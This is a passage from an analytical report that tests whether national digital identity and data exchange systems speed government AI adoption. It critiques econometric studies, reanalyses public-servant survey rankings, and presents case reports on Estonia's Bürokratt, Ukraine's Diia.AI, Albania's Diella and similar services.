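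Zakharkina's study is weak evidence about infrastructure, though, because its outcome is the quality of government, not AI use. The claim is also about existing infrastructure, and fixed effects remove the effect of any system that didn't change during the study. Estonia has had its data exchange layer since 2001, so in a study of 2021 to 2024, any advantage from the layer is absorbed into Estonia's *α*ᵢ and left out of the estimate.

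Spivakovskyy, Kesoyan and colleagues (2026), in *E-government development*, appear to find the opposite pattern. They predicted the EGDI scores of 170 countries in 2020, 2022 and 2024 from their AI readiness. The coefficient was 0.17 with country fixed effects and 0.35 with random effects, both highly significant. They transformed both indices first, so the coefficients do not convert simply into index points. They conclude that progress comes mainly from reforms within countries and that lasting differences between countries matter little.

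The paper's own numbers are evidence against its conclusion, which depends on a Mundlak model. This model adds each country's average readiness as a second predictor to separate lasting differences between countries from changes over time. A country's average does not change over time, so a model with country fixed effects cannot estimate a coefficient for it, yet the paper reports one. A correct Mundlak model with random effects should also reproduce the fixed-effects coefficient of 0.17, but this one gives 0.35. The variable labelled as a country average is probably something else, perhaps an average for each year.

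A random-effects estimate is a weighted average of the slope within countries and the slope between them. If the slope within countries is 0.17 and the weighted average is 0.35, the slope between countries must be steeper than 0.35. Lasting differences between countries therefore seem to matter more than changes within them, as Zakharkina found. Spivakovskyy and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller study of 36 countries, using Stanford University's AI Vibrancy Score, a measure of AI research, development and adoption. Countries with high AI scores had better e-government, but a country's e-government did not improve as its score rose.

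The study also reverses the claim by treating AI readiness as the cause and e-government as the result. The data cannot show which direction is right, because swapping the two variables in a single-predictor regression changes the size of the slope but not its sign or, in the standard calculation, its p-value. Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Korea have much better e-government than their AI readiness predicts. Spivakovskyy and colleagues suggest that such countries are good at converting AI readiness into digital services. However, Estonia built its digital services long before Oxford Insights began to rate AI readiness, so a simpler explanation is that e-government came first.

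Both studies use the same readiness index. Spivakovskyy and colleagues compare it with the EGDI, which supplies some of the index's data. They acknowledge that they did not control for income, internet access or institutional quality. Rich, well-run countries tend to score high on both measures, which would produce much of the correlation even if neither affected the other.

### Studies that measure infrastructure or adoption more directly

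To measure AI readiness, Amaral and colleagues sorted the 27 EU countries into six groups using nine indicators, including use of electronic identity, online dealings with public authorities, internet banking, digital skills and the share of forms that governments pre-fill. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for many indicators, reduced the nine to two: citizens' digital skills and engagement, and the transparency and availability of services. In Finland, 86% of people use electronic identity for public services, compared with under 2% in Romania.

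None of the nine indicators measures AI. Under the study's definition, a country with good digital services is ready for AI, so the study cannot test whether such services lead to AI use. It does show how much digital government differs within one fairly rich region. Amaral and colleagues also note that Oxford Insights' 2024 index put Latvia well behind northern Europe, alongside Bulgaria and Romania. Yet Latvia is one of the OECD's seven. Latvian officials may have counted small systems, or the index may have missed something that lets a small state adopt AI quickly.

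A survey of officials can measure adoption more directly. *From Vision to Validation* (Albous and Anouze, 2025) surveyed 203 mid-level and senior government employees in the six Gulf monarchies. It grouped their answers into technical infrastructure, organisational readiness and governance environment, which includes top-down policy mandates, and estimated how strongly each was associated with success in implementing AI. Infrastructure and mandates had the strongest influence, and organisational readiness mattered less in the early stages. The model explained 70% of the variance in outcomes.

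This supports the importance of infrastructure to some extent, but it also supports the common-cause theory, since a ruler who can order ministries to use AI can also order them to connect their databases. The Gulf states score between 91.7 and 100 on ITU's index of information and communications technology, against a world average of 74.8, so a study within the region provides little evidence about states with poor infrastructure. Because officials rated both the conditions and the results, those enthusiastic about AI may have scored everything highly, which would raise the 70%.

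Wang, Xiao and Liang (2024), in *Exploring cross-national divide in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, come closest to a worldwide study with adoption as the outcome. They trained models made of many decision trees, then estimated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Internet security and internet use mattered, as did regulatory quality, government effectiveness, government spending, the rule of law, control of corruption, globalisation, median age and income per head. Most of these describe a rich, well-run country. Data exchange and digital identity are not among the important factors.

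Wang and colleagues treat adoption as a continuum, but their outcome seems to be a readiness score. They illustrate the gap between governments with Oxford Insights' figures, which range from 85 for the United States to 13 for Afghanistan. They also find points beyond which a factor's influence changes sharply or reverses, so a gain in internet use might help one state much more than another. These patterns help predict a country's score, but they do not show what would happen if the country changed a factor.

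Overlap between predictors also makes it hard to isolate the effect of digital infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mature on Its Own*, a preprint, explains 95% of the variation in a Latin American AI index with measures of innovation, infrastructure, e-government and AI governance. But these measures are so closely correlated that innovation, infrastructure and e-government lose much of their individual statistical significance. If infrastructure and e-government had a correlation of 0.9, for example, the uncertainty around each one's coefficient would be about 2.3 times as large as if they were unrelated.

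### What a fair test would need

None of these studies has later AI use as its outcome and earlier infrastructure as its predictor. A fair test would need the year in which each government first used each kind of AI for real work, and the state of its infrastructure some years before. It could then estimate

*h*ᵢ(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁ exchangeᵢ + *β*₂ identityᵢ + *β*₃ lawᵢ + *γ* controlsᵢ)

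The left side is the chance that state *i* starts in year *t* if it has not started before then. The term *h*₀(*t*) is that chance for a state with none of the layers and average values for the controls, such as income and government effectiveness. If exp(*β*₁) were 1.5, a state with data exchange would be about 50% more likely to start in any given year than a similar state without it, which is the difference between 20% and 30% in the earlier example. This method uses start dates, so it still works when nearly every state has started.

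Part of the data exists. According to its *2025 Central Government GovTech Maturity Index Online Survey Guidance Note*, the World Bank asks officials when their state launched its data exchange platform, and has them rate its use from "minimal" to "extensive" and supply logs or reports as evidence. The ratings are new, so they don't cover use in 2015, but the launch dates go back far enough. A comparable record of AI systems, with dates and some measure of how many cases they handle, is missing. Staff surveys such as the one in Public First's *Methodology*, which covers 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries, can help fill this gap for AI assistants that staff use.

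The number of countries also limits what a study can detect. With 36 countries, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.45 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 countries, and separating three layers that often appear together would take more. This is one reason to compare agencies within a country. Since many public institutions have yet to connect to their national data-sharing system, a researcher could check whether agencies that joined early used AI before those that joined late. Agencies in one country share national wealth, laws and political leadership, so none of those could explain the difference. Well-managed agencies may both join early and adopt AI early, so the study would need to account for each agency's budget and skills, or find a country where the government connected agencies in an order unrelated to how well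 they were run.

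## What surveys of public servants show

Surveys of officials come closer to measuring adoption than the rankings, which score governments from outside, because officials report whether they use AI in their own work. This mostly means using staff assistants. *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) is useful for testing the claim about digital infrastructure because it covers both rich and middle-income countries. Public First, a British research company, produced it for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, with sponsorship from Google. It recommends using cloud services to get past legacy systems and buying training from "trusted technology providers". Because Google sells cloud services, these recommendations deserve more suspicion than the survey answers.

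### How the index works

Public First surveyed 3,335 public sector workers online between 15 November and 5 December 2025, with roughly 300 in each of ten countries. It grouped their answers into five indicators:

- Enthusiasm is how positive staff feel about AI, and how often they report good experiences with it.
- Education covers training, confidence in one's own knowledge, and whether a lack of skills holds people back.
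- Enablement covers approved tools, technical support and investment by the employer.
- Empowerment is whether the rules are clear and staff feel sure that they are allowed to use AI.
- Embedding is how far staff see AI built into everyday systems and processes.

Public First converts every answer to a number between 0 and 1, reversing the questions about barriers so that higher is always better. It averages each person's answers within an indicator, averages the five indicators with equal weight, and converts the result to a score out of 100. India, for example, scores 71, 63, 48, 59 and 50 on the five indicators and 58 overall. Most of the index describes working conditions and attitudes, so despite its name it is closer to a measure of readiness, as staff experience it, than to a count of who uses AI.

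Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India are the top tier, the "advanced adopters". The United Kingdom, the United States, South Africa and Brazil are "uneven adopters", and Germany, France and Japan are "cautious adopters". Across the ten countries, 74% of respondents use AI, and most of them started within the past year. Only 18% think their government uses it very effectively, and half say worries about data security or privacy are a barrier.

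The headline claim that 80% of public servants find AI empowering cannot be right as stated. The press release that makes it, ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI While Government Frameworks Are Still Evolving* (2026), also gives 79% for countries with clear guidance and far lower figures elsewhere, so the overall share must be below 79%. In the United Kingdom it is 39%, according to Public First's factsheet on the country. The 80% may refer only to some respondents, such as people who already use AI.

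### Do countries with better digital government score higher?

If existing digital systems speed up the use of AI by staff, countries that rank high on the UN's e-government index (EGDI) should tend to score high in Public First's survey. The 2024 EGDI predates the survey, as this test requires, but only part of the index reflects a government's own systems. The GovTech Maturity Index would fit the claim better, but it does not distinguish well between advanced states.

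Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. Each country gets a rank on both lists, and *d* is the difference between its two ranks. For *n* countries the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The scores below come from Public First and the world ranks from the United Nations' *Country Data*. Singapore and India tie for second place, so each gets rank 2.5.

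| Country | Public First score | Rank by score | EGDI world rank, 2024 | EGDI rank among the ten | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 58 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| India | 58 | 2.5 | 97 | 10 | −7.5 | 56.25 |
| South Africa | 55 | 4 | 40 | 8 | −4 | 16 |
| Brazil | 49 | 5 | 50 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
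| United States | 45 | 7 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 44 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Japan | 43 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| France | 42 | 10 | 34 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 142.5, so *ρ* = 1 − 855/990, or about 0.14. With ten countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this one is not significantly different from zero. It is also compatible with true values from roughly −0.55 to 0.7. A true correlation would have to be around 0.8 for a study of ten countries to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

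The result also depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. Without India, *ρ* rises to 0.35. Without Saudi Arabia and Singapore, it falls to −0.57, because all three middle-income countries then score above the five remaining rich ones. Neither figure is significant. Among the indicators, enablement has a correlation of 0.38 with the EGDI and enthusiasm only 0.05. Digital government might help agencies supply tools while doing little to change how staff feel about them, but with ten countries the difference could easily be due to chance.

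### How far the samples can be trusted

Panel companies recruited the respondents from people who had signed up to take online surveys for a small payment. They are probably more comfortable with digital tools than their colleagues. Managers and senior leaders make up 40% of the sample, and frontline workers only 13%.

Other surveys in the United States give lower figures. According to Public First, 76% of American public servants use AI in their personal lives, and 72% of those also use it at work. That is about 55% of all public servants, not counting any who use it only at work. Gallup found 43% among US public-sector employees, as reported in Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Workers Are Rapidly Embracing AI* (2026). A Hoover Institution survey of more than a thousand civil servants in twelve states found that one in four used generative AI for work. Differences in wording, timing and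 the jobs covered explain some of the gap, but all three surveys found that roughly a quarter or more of respondents use AI at work.

Singapore, by contrast, has an official figure that closely resembles a panel result. About 80% of its 150,000 public sector workers have used AI tools at work, according to GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*.

The bias is likely to be largest in the countries that most affect the correlation. An Indian or South African official who belongs to an online panel is probably less typical of the public workforce than a British one, since many of their colleagues have poorer internet access or do no desk work. If the bias raised the scores of India, South Africa and Brazil by 10 points each, correcting for it would lift *ρ* from 0.14 to 0.51. If it raised them by 15 points, correcting for it would lift *ρ* to 0.85,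 which is statistically significant. Nobody knows the size of the bias, so the weak correlation is poor evidence for or against the claim.

People in different countries may also answer the same question differently. In Saudi Arabia, 95% of respondents are optimistic about AI in the public sector, compared with 33% in France. Saudi Arabia came first on all five indicators, and Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of its officials use AI daily. Training is also common there, at 84%, though half said it focused more on compliance than on practical skills. Some of the enthusiasm is surely real, but Saudi officials may also be reluctant to criticise a programme the country's leadership promotes.

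Scores in the middle of the table are close together. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, a gap between two countries with 300 respondents each would have to exceed about three points to be statistically significant. The differences among Germany, Japan and France would then not be significant, nor would the difference between Brazil and the United Kingdom.

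### India and Brazil

India looks like the clearest counterexample to the claim. It is in the top tier, although Public First says its "systems and integration lag". It ranked 97th on the EGDI, and its enablement score, 48, is the lowest of its five indicator scores. Enthusiasm alone does not explain India's place, since without that indicator its score would be 55, still third.

But India has built much of the infrastructure in question. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption* factsheet on India credits the country's rapid adoption partly to "a strong digital public infrastructure", naming Aadhaar, the national digital identity, and India Stack, the shared platforms built around it. This seems to conflict with the summary on lagging systems unless the two refer to different things. Identity and payment systems are national, while the AI tools an official can use depend on the office.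 The EGDI may also understate India's progress. The United Nations' *2024 UN E-Government Survey* (2024) warns that the index may miss progress by state governments in large federal countries.

The factsheet also gives reasons to doubt that infrastructure explains much of the everyday use of AI, such as asking a chatbot to shorten a memo, which doesn't require Aadhaar. Indian officials' main motives are to do better work (63%), to gain skills useful for their careers (54%) and curiosity (40%), and 72% say that ways of using AI spread informally through their teams.

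Brazil is the better test, because it has strong digital identity and payment systems but does badly at providing staff with AI tools. Public First's factsheet on Brazil gives it an enablement score of 41, the joint lowest, and reports that 61% of staff say their organisation doesn't provide what they need to use AI effectively. Two-thirds are entirely or mostly self-taught. The national platform, gov.br, lets citizens log in, but it doesn't provide municipal clerks with AI assistant licences or training.

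A survey of Brazilian agencies, rather than their staff, points to the same conclusion. Cetic.br (2026), a Brazilian internet research centre, found that 59% of federal and state bodies used AI, compared with only 27% of municipalities, where the main barrier was lack of training. The national identity system is available across the country, so it cannot explain this gap, but differences in money, skills and the quality of each agency's own records might.

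### Permission and training

Several countries with good digital government score poorly because their staff lack permission or training. According to Public First's factsheet, 80% of officials in Japan, which ranks 13th on the EGDI, do not feel confident using AI, 59% have had no training, and more than a quarter say their workplace discourages or restricts it. Three in ten have never used AI at work. In South Africa, which ranks 40th, one in five have never used it at work, according to Public First.

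The British factsheet describes the country's challenge as weak support and guidance, "not infrastructure or access". More than half of British officials have had no AI training, and 46% say leaders give no clear direction. Only 17% use AI for advanced or technical tasks.

Unclear rules seem to lead officials to hide their AI use in India and to hold back from using it in Germany. In India only 29% of officials say their organisation has a formal AI policy, and over 70% have used AI without their manager knowing. In Germany 32% are unsure whether their workplace has a policy, but most have never used AI without their manager knowing. Over a third have never used it at work, even though 62% feel confident with the tools. Public First attributes this to a culture of compliance. Clear permission would probably increase use in Germany and mainly make existing use visible in India.

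Hidden use of AI is a form of adoption, but it is hard to call safe. Among enthusiastic users whose employers provide few tools, 64% log in with personal accounts. If one of them pastes a family's case file into a chatbot and copies a wrong summary into a decision, the agency has no log of the exchange and may never find the source of the mistake.

An older survey also linked AI adoption to management. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi (2024) surveyed 576 public managers in seven EU countries for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?*, they associated adoption with leadership support, an innovative culture, a clear AI strategy and in-house expertise. Their survey shares the Gulf survey's weakness of relying on people's own ratings of both the conditions and the result.

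### Embedded tools that staff do not use

Public First found that 39% of officials in places where AI is well embedded but enthusiasm is low have never used an AI tool, and concluded that "good systems fail without enthusiasm". If so, connecting AI to government systems does not guarantee that officials will use it. Digital infrastructure alone would do even less to encourage use, because it is further removed from officials' daily work.

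The causation could also run the other way. The enthusiasm indicator includes how often people report good experiences with AI, and people who have never used it have none to report, so they score low almost by definition. The group is also probably small, since the index scores for embedding and enthusiasm tend to rise and fall together across countries. If it had 100 members, the margin of error would be about ten points either way.

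In high-empowerment workplaces, 91% of staff feel confident using AI, against 45% in low-empowerment ones. This finding has a similar weakness. The empowerment score includes how confident staff feel that their use of AI is allowed, so someone who is generally self-assured would score well on both measures. An employer could test the effect properly by issuing clear rules in some offices a few months before others and comparing how much staff use the tools.

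### What officials cannot report

Staff surveys are a good way to find out whether officials have an AI assistant, know the rules and have had training. They are much less useful for studying scoring systems, which a handful of specialists may run for a whole country. If one official in a thousand works with a fraud model, a random sample of 300 officials has a 74% chance of including none of them, even if the model ranks every tax return.

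Service agents are even harder to detect, because they are meant to handle transactions without an official. Officials in a country whose chatbot answered most public enquiries might truthfully report that they never use AI. Identity and data exchange should matter most for service agents, so a survey of this kind can't test the strongest version of the claim.

The two kinds of evidence give very different pictures of France. *Which countries are the worst and best in the public sector AI race?* (Min, 2026) reports that France came last in Public First's index and that about 45% of its officials never use AI at work. Yet France is also one of the seven countries in the OECD's survey that use AI in all four areas of government work. Both can be true because specialist teams can run AI systems in every area even if many other officials never use AI at work.

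The survey's results on staff assistants fit the complements and substitutes theories about equally well, since both predict little or no lead for digital states. They fit the common-cause theory less well. If good administration drove the use of assistants, Germany and Japan should be near the top with Singapore, but they are close to the bottom. However, a fairly modest bias in the Indian, South African and Brazilian samples would overturn this argument.

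## Case reports: countries that built identity and data exchange first

Staff surveys miss AI service agents, but governments usually announce the ones they launch and publish some figures. We can therefore roughly test the claim on seven countries that already had a digital identity and a way to exchange data between agencies. If those layers speed up AI, these countries should also have had working AI services first. Most of the figures come from governments and their suppliers, which all have an interest in being first, and several of the best-known projects are still only plans. Machine-readable law plays little part in the comparison, because none of the seven is known to run a national AI service on published legal code.

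### Estonia

Estonia has had both layers for longer than almost any other state. Its data exchange system, X-Road, went into use in December 2001, and the first identity cards with a chip followed in January 2002. Estonians now log in with their electronic identities nearly 500 million times a year and give more than 100 million legally binding digital signatures, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). The logins average about one a day for each of the country's roughly 1.4 million residents. Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government and led the writing of *The Agentic State*.

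The first AI system to rely heavily on Estonia's identity and data exchange layers was probably OTT, which the Unemployment Insurance Fund has used since 2020, when X-Road was already more than 18 years old. OTT uses registry records to score how likely a jobseeker is to find work, so that counsellors can give more time to people with poor prospects.

For citizens, the government planned Bürokratt, a single assistant for all public services. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) dates the project's vision paper to 24 February 2020. Two years later, Computer Weekly's *The birth of Estonia’s digital civil servant* (2022) reported that Bürokratt would start operating that May and would submit applications and make payments by voice command. The Estonian Information System Authority was still developing it in November 2022, according to its *Virtual assistant brings the benefits of technologies to every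 citizen* (2022). The European Commission then listed a speech and text assistant, due by the end of 2025, among the projects EU recovery money would support.

By October 2025, 18 organisations used Estonia's Bürokratt assistant, including the tax authority, the health insurance fund and at least one rural municipality. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, reports that count and says few results are public. According to a European Commission page, the ambition is for Bürokratt to offer about 3,000 government e-services by text and voice. More than six years after the vision paper, it mostly answers questions. In June 2026, RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* described it as a tool that helps people find information and passes them to a customer service representative if it gets stuck.

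Lack of money does not explain the delay. Estonia's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, told Computer Weekly that the platform cost a little under €500,000, less than a year of commercial chatbot licences for the agencies that wanted them. The recovery money came to €53 million, although it also covered a second project to centralise government IT.

Timing explains more, because Bürokratt's designers started almost three years before ChatGPT, when a chatbot needed staff to write answers and example questions for each topic. Estonia then had to rebuild it around large language models. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* describes a plan to add such a model, with search over agencies' own databases, and to turn to personalised agents from 2026. This is a small case of lock-in, in the chatbot rather than the exchange layer.

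Estonia may also have less need for an agent. Since 2019 its Social Insurance Board has offered family benefits to new parents without waiting for an application, and its tax authority pre-fills most of a tax return. Both services use ordinary software. Good infrastructure can therefore reduce demand for AI, an effect missing from the claim that infrastructure speeds up adoption.

Estonia's newest plan, which concerns what AI agents may do, would give them their own digital identities. Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced it in June 2026 in the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. The plan is meant to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026). *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026) reports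 that the government also wants to track decisions that AI systems make.

In Ilves's example, an accountant who files a company's tax return logs in as herself. The tax authority's system records that she is not the owner, which of its more than 190 permissions she holds, and when they expire. If an AI agent uses the owner's login, the system can't distinguish it from the owner. Under the design officials are discussing, a person would request one linked identity for all their software. Its code would have the same format as the national personal code but come from a separate series, perhaps beginning with 9. The person would then attach limited mandates to this identity, and could replace one agent with another without a new identity. Ilves stresses that the plan gives agents no legal personhood.

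Estonia's plan to give AI agents digital identities is not yet in operation. A government spokesman told the news agency EFE that much work remains before Estonia can issue the first code, according to ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The Estonian Information System Authority will test permission checks, and evidence of what agents did, on one complete service in a project that runs until April 2028. The plan is still good evidence that identity and data exchange layers complement AI, because Estonia can extend rules that already govern how people act for each other. A state without such rules would have to write them first.

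### Ukraine

Ukraine's identity and data exchange layers are about eighteen years younger than Estonia's. Its data exchange layer, Trembita, is based on X-Road. The European Commission (2019) says the government launched Trembita in 2018, while the e-Governance Academy, the Estonian non-profit that helped install it, gives 2019. A presentation by the academy's Burba and Rudenko (2025) resolves most of the conflict by listing research from 2013 to 2016, development from 2017 to 2018, trial operation in 2019 and full operation from 4 January 2020. Diia, the government's app and portal, which also serves as a digital identity, followed in early 2020.

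An exchange layer is of little use until agencies join it. Ukraine's Trembita grew from 70 participating organisations and 30 connected registers in 2020 to 283 organisations and 181 registers by April 2025. According to another e-Governance Academy article, large agencies at first hesitated to commit to an unknown system. The country's leaders overcame this by using Trembita for popular services, beginning with e-Baby, a package for parents of newborns. Cybernetica, the Estonian company that supplied the technology, now reports 22 million users and more than 23 billion exchanges.

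The first public AI tool in Ukraine's Diia did not need the country's identity and data exchange systems, and a state with no exchange layer could have bought much the same tool. In June 2025 the digital ministry launched a support assistant based on ChatGPT, which advised people through Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger. In its first month it closed 52% of the requests that had previously gone to an operator, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in “Diia” are already processed*. By February 2026 it was resolving more than 90% of enquiries, across more than 165 services, and had helped over a million people, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026).

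Diia.AI does use the identity and data exchange layers. It went live on the portal on 1 September 2025, five years and eight months after Trembita entered full operation. At launch it could complete one service, an income certificate (Kyrychenko, 2025, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*). The user asks for the certificate in ordinary language, and the agent fills in the data and sends the document to the user's account and email.

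The early figures should be read with caution. On the first day, 4,364 people sent Diia.AI about 19,000 messages and obtained 425 certificates. According to dev.ua, that was 23% of all those Ukrainians ordered that day, which implies a total of about 1,850. Dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"* reports that by the end of the month the service had 35,000 users and had produced a little over 1,000 certificates. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reports more than 200,000 users and just over 6,000 certificates by March 2026.

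That is about three certificates for every hundred users, or about 30 a day. If Ukrainians kept ordering about 1,850 a day, the agent's share fell from 23% to roughly 2%. Many users were probably curious or had a question, and people who wanted the certificate could still get it from the menu. The infrastructure had already made the service easy, so the agent saved only a few clicks.

The agent became available in the Diia mobile app on 14 May 2026. It can issue residence certificates for adults and children and notify people of traffic fines. It supplies a payment link for a fine, but the driver still makes the payment, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). Usage was far higher than on the portal. The agent reached a million people in its first week, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026), and 3 million in its first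 month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

The agent's 3 million users are about 14% of the 22 million people who use the app. That is a large share for a new tool, but it may include people who only opened a message about a fine. If the agent issued documents at the same rate per user as the portal, its 3 million users would have received about 90,000 documents. The true number could be much higher because the app offers more services.

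By late September 2026 the agent could also fetch a credit report, Ukraine's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, writes in his column *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (24 Канал, 2026). It checks whether the person still has a free report this year, takes their verified tax number, sends the request to the credit bureau and returns a PDF in the chat. Because the tax number is already verified, the user doesn't have to type it and the bureau knows who is asking. Software masks personal data before a request goes to the language model, Google's cloud-based Gemini.

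After a year, Diia.AI could complete four kinds of document, start one kind of payment, and advise on more than 150 services. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine had originally planned to start with the ten most requested services (*Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app*, 2025). Even with the Trembita data exchange in place, Dmytro Ovcharenko, a technical director at the ministry, named integration with registries among the hardest parts of the work, along with scale and security.

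The agent cannot yet handle larger requests such as "I want to open a business", though this is planned. Users can already speak to it on the portal, and the ministry hoped to offer voice in the mobile app by the end of 2026. The agent was still in open beta when it was added to the app, and the published figures do not include an error rate.

### Albania

Ukraine's ministry calls Diia.AI the first state AI agent in the world to provide services. GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world’s first government AI agent* accepts this and notes that Estonia, Singapore and Britain already had assistants that did not complete services. Albania has some grounds to dispute the claim, because its assistant, Diella, appeared in January 2025 on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. By September 2025, by the government's count, Diella had helped to issue 36,600 documents and provide nearly 1,000 services.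 Whether Diella was first depends on how much of this work it did itself rather than guiding people to the right page.

Albania has issued electronic identity cards since 2009, and an interoperability platform links its registers to e-Albania, the government's online portal. In May 2022 the government stopped taking in-person applications for most services, so people had to use the portal. A cyberattack that July, which the United States and Microsoft blamed on Iran, forced the government to take the portal offline for a time. Because almost every application already went through one portal, a single AI assistant could reach nearly everyone who needed a government document.

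Diella became famous in September 2025, when Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Legally, Rama was responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Opposition politicians objected that the constitution requires ministers to be people. The government did not say at the time which people would check the system's decisions or how it would prevent anyone from manipulating them.

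Evaluating tenders requires more judgement from an AI system than issuing certificates, where it only has to look up the right answer in a registry and print it. For a tender, the system has to assess whether a bid meets the specification, whether the price is plausible and whether two bidders secretly have the same owner. A company registry can help with ownership if its entries are accurate, but it can't settle the other two questions. Before the AI receives any bids, a corrupt official can also write a specification that only one company meets.

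Albania has run its tenders electronically since 2009, which made them more visible but did not end corruption. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the head of the National Agency for Information Society, which built Diella, under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case was about people rather than the AI, but it shows a weakness in the plan to have Diella judge tenders, because whoever controls the system may also have something to gain from the results. Diella's document services were in operation, but its role as an incorruptible minister was still only promised.

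### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE launched UAE Pass, its national digital identity, in October 2018. Abu Dhabi opened TAMM, a single portal for the emirate's services, at about the same time. The federal government and the individual emirates run separate data exchange systems, so data exchange has no single start date. Abu Dhabi added an AI assistant to TAMM in October 2024. A year later it presented TAMM AutoGov, which it called the world's first AI public servant. AutoGov handles recurring tasks, such as renewing licences and paying bills, for users who set it up.

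Outside observers are more restrained. In August 2026, Parazzoli and Monge still described TAMM as "building conversational access to cross-agency workflows". The TAMM portal offers more than 1,000 services, but that figure doesn't show how many an agent can complete. *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* (Al Hammadi, 2026) links to a Gulf News article. According to its headline, the UAE's first agentic AI service was for renewing trade licences in Ajman, one of the smallest emirates, though claims to be first seem easy to make.

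The federal targets are much larger than anything in operation. The government aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years (Kyslyi, *Епоха AI-агентів*, RBC-Ukraine, 2026). In June 2026 it also announced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which will bring public data, AI and digital government into one national body (Aldane, *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority*). The new authority is a sign of political direction, but also of a gap in the infrastructure, because a country whose data systems already worked as one would have less reason to merge the bodies that run them.

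Money is not a constraint for Abu Dhabi, which has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion, or roughly $850 per resident) for its digital strategy from 2025 to 2027, with the aim of becoming the first "AI-native" government. Partners at the consultancy Deloitte told Al Hammadi that moving beyond pilots still requires connected data, secure integration and modern platforms. Deloitte sells such work, but the point is consistent with Ukraine's experience of integrating registries.

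### Singapore and India

Singapore and India also built identity and data exchange early, but their best-documented AI tools are of a different kind. Singapore introduced Singpass, its digital identity, in 2003. In 2016 it added Myinfo, which fills in online forms with data that agencies already hold, and set up GovTech, an agency whose engineers build shared software for the whole government. GovTech's products include VICA, a platform on which agencies build chatbots, and Pair, a staff assistant that dates from 2023.

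Most of the 80% of Singapore's public servants who have used AI at work probably did so through Pair, the government's staff assistant. Kyslyi attributes the whole figure to Pair in the second column and counts more than 20,000 custom bots, one for every seven or eight officials. Singpass, the national identity system, contributed almost nothing to this use. Pair needed a central team with engineers, a budget and the authority to offer one tool to every ministry. Singpass and Pair look like two products of the same capable administration, as the common-cause theory predicts.

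India issued the first Aadhaar identity number in September 2010. DigiLocker, which opened in 2015, lets agencies place official documents in a person's online account, and more than 500 million people have signed up. Citizens share these documents with offices themselves, so DigiLocker is only a partial exchange layer. In July 2022 the government added Bhashini, a shared service for speech recognition and translation across India's official languages that agencies and companies can connect to their own software.

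Bhashini does not depend on Aadhaar, because translation doesn't require knowing who the user is, but it made later services possible. In September 2023 the agriculture ministry launched Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that farmers can speak to in their own language about PM-KISAN, a cash payment of 6,000 rupees a year. It can check whether a farmer's application has gone through and whether the money has arrived, using records that the ministry links to Aadhaar. In 2025 the ministry reported more than 20,000 queries a day, or about one a year for every 13 of the nearly 100 million recipients.

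India launched Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot for farmers, thirteen years after Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and ten months after ChatGPT. The digital infrastructure was in place long before the AI was ready. India also treats AI as part of that infrastructure, since a state that has one good translation service can reuse it in every ministry. Kisan e-Mitra answers questions and reports the status of payments, while enrolment and identity checks, whose effects Indian trials have measured, run through other channels.

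### Saudi Arabia and how long the layers take to build

An early start on identity and data exchange matters little if a state can build them quickly. Saudi Arabia ranked 49th on the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index in 2020, 3rd in 2022 and 2nd in 2025, when it scored 99.64%, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 2nd globally in digital government* (2025). Ahmed Al-Suwaiyan, who heads the Digital Government Authority, credits the leadership's support and cooperation between agencies. Taken at face value, these rankings suggest that a rich and determined government can close most of the gap in two years.

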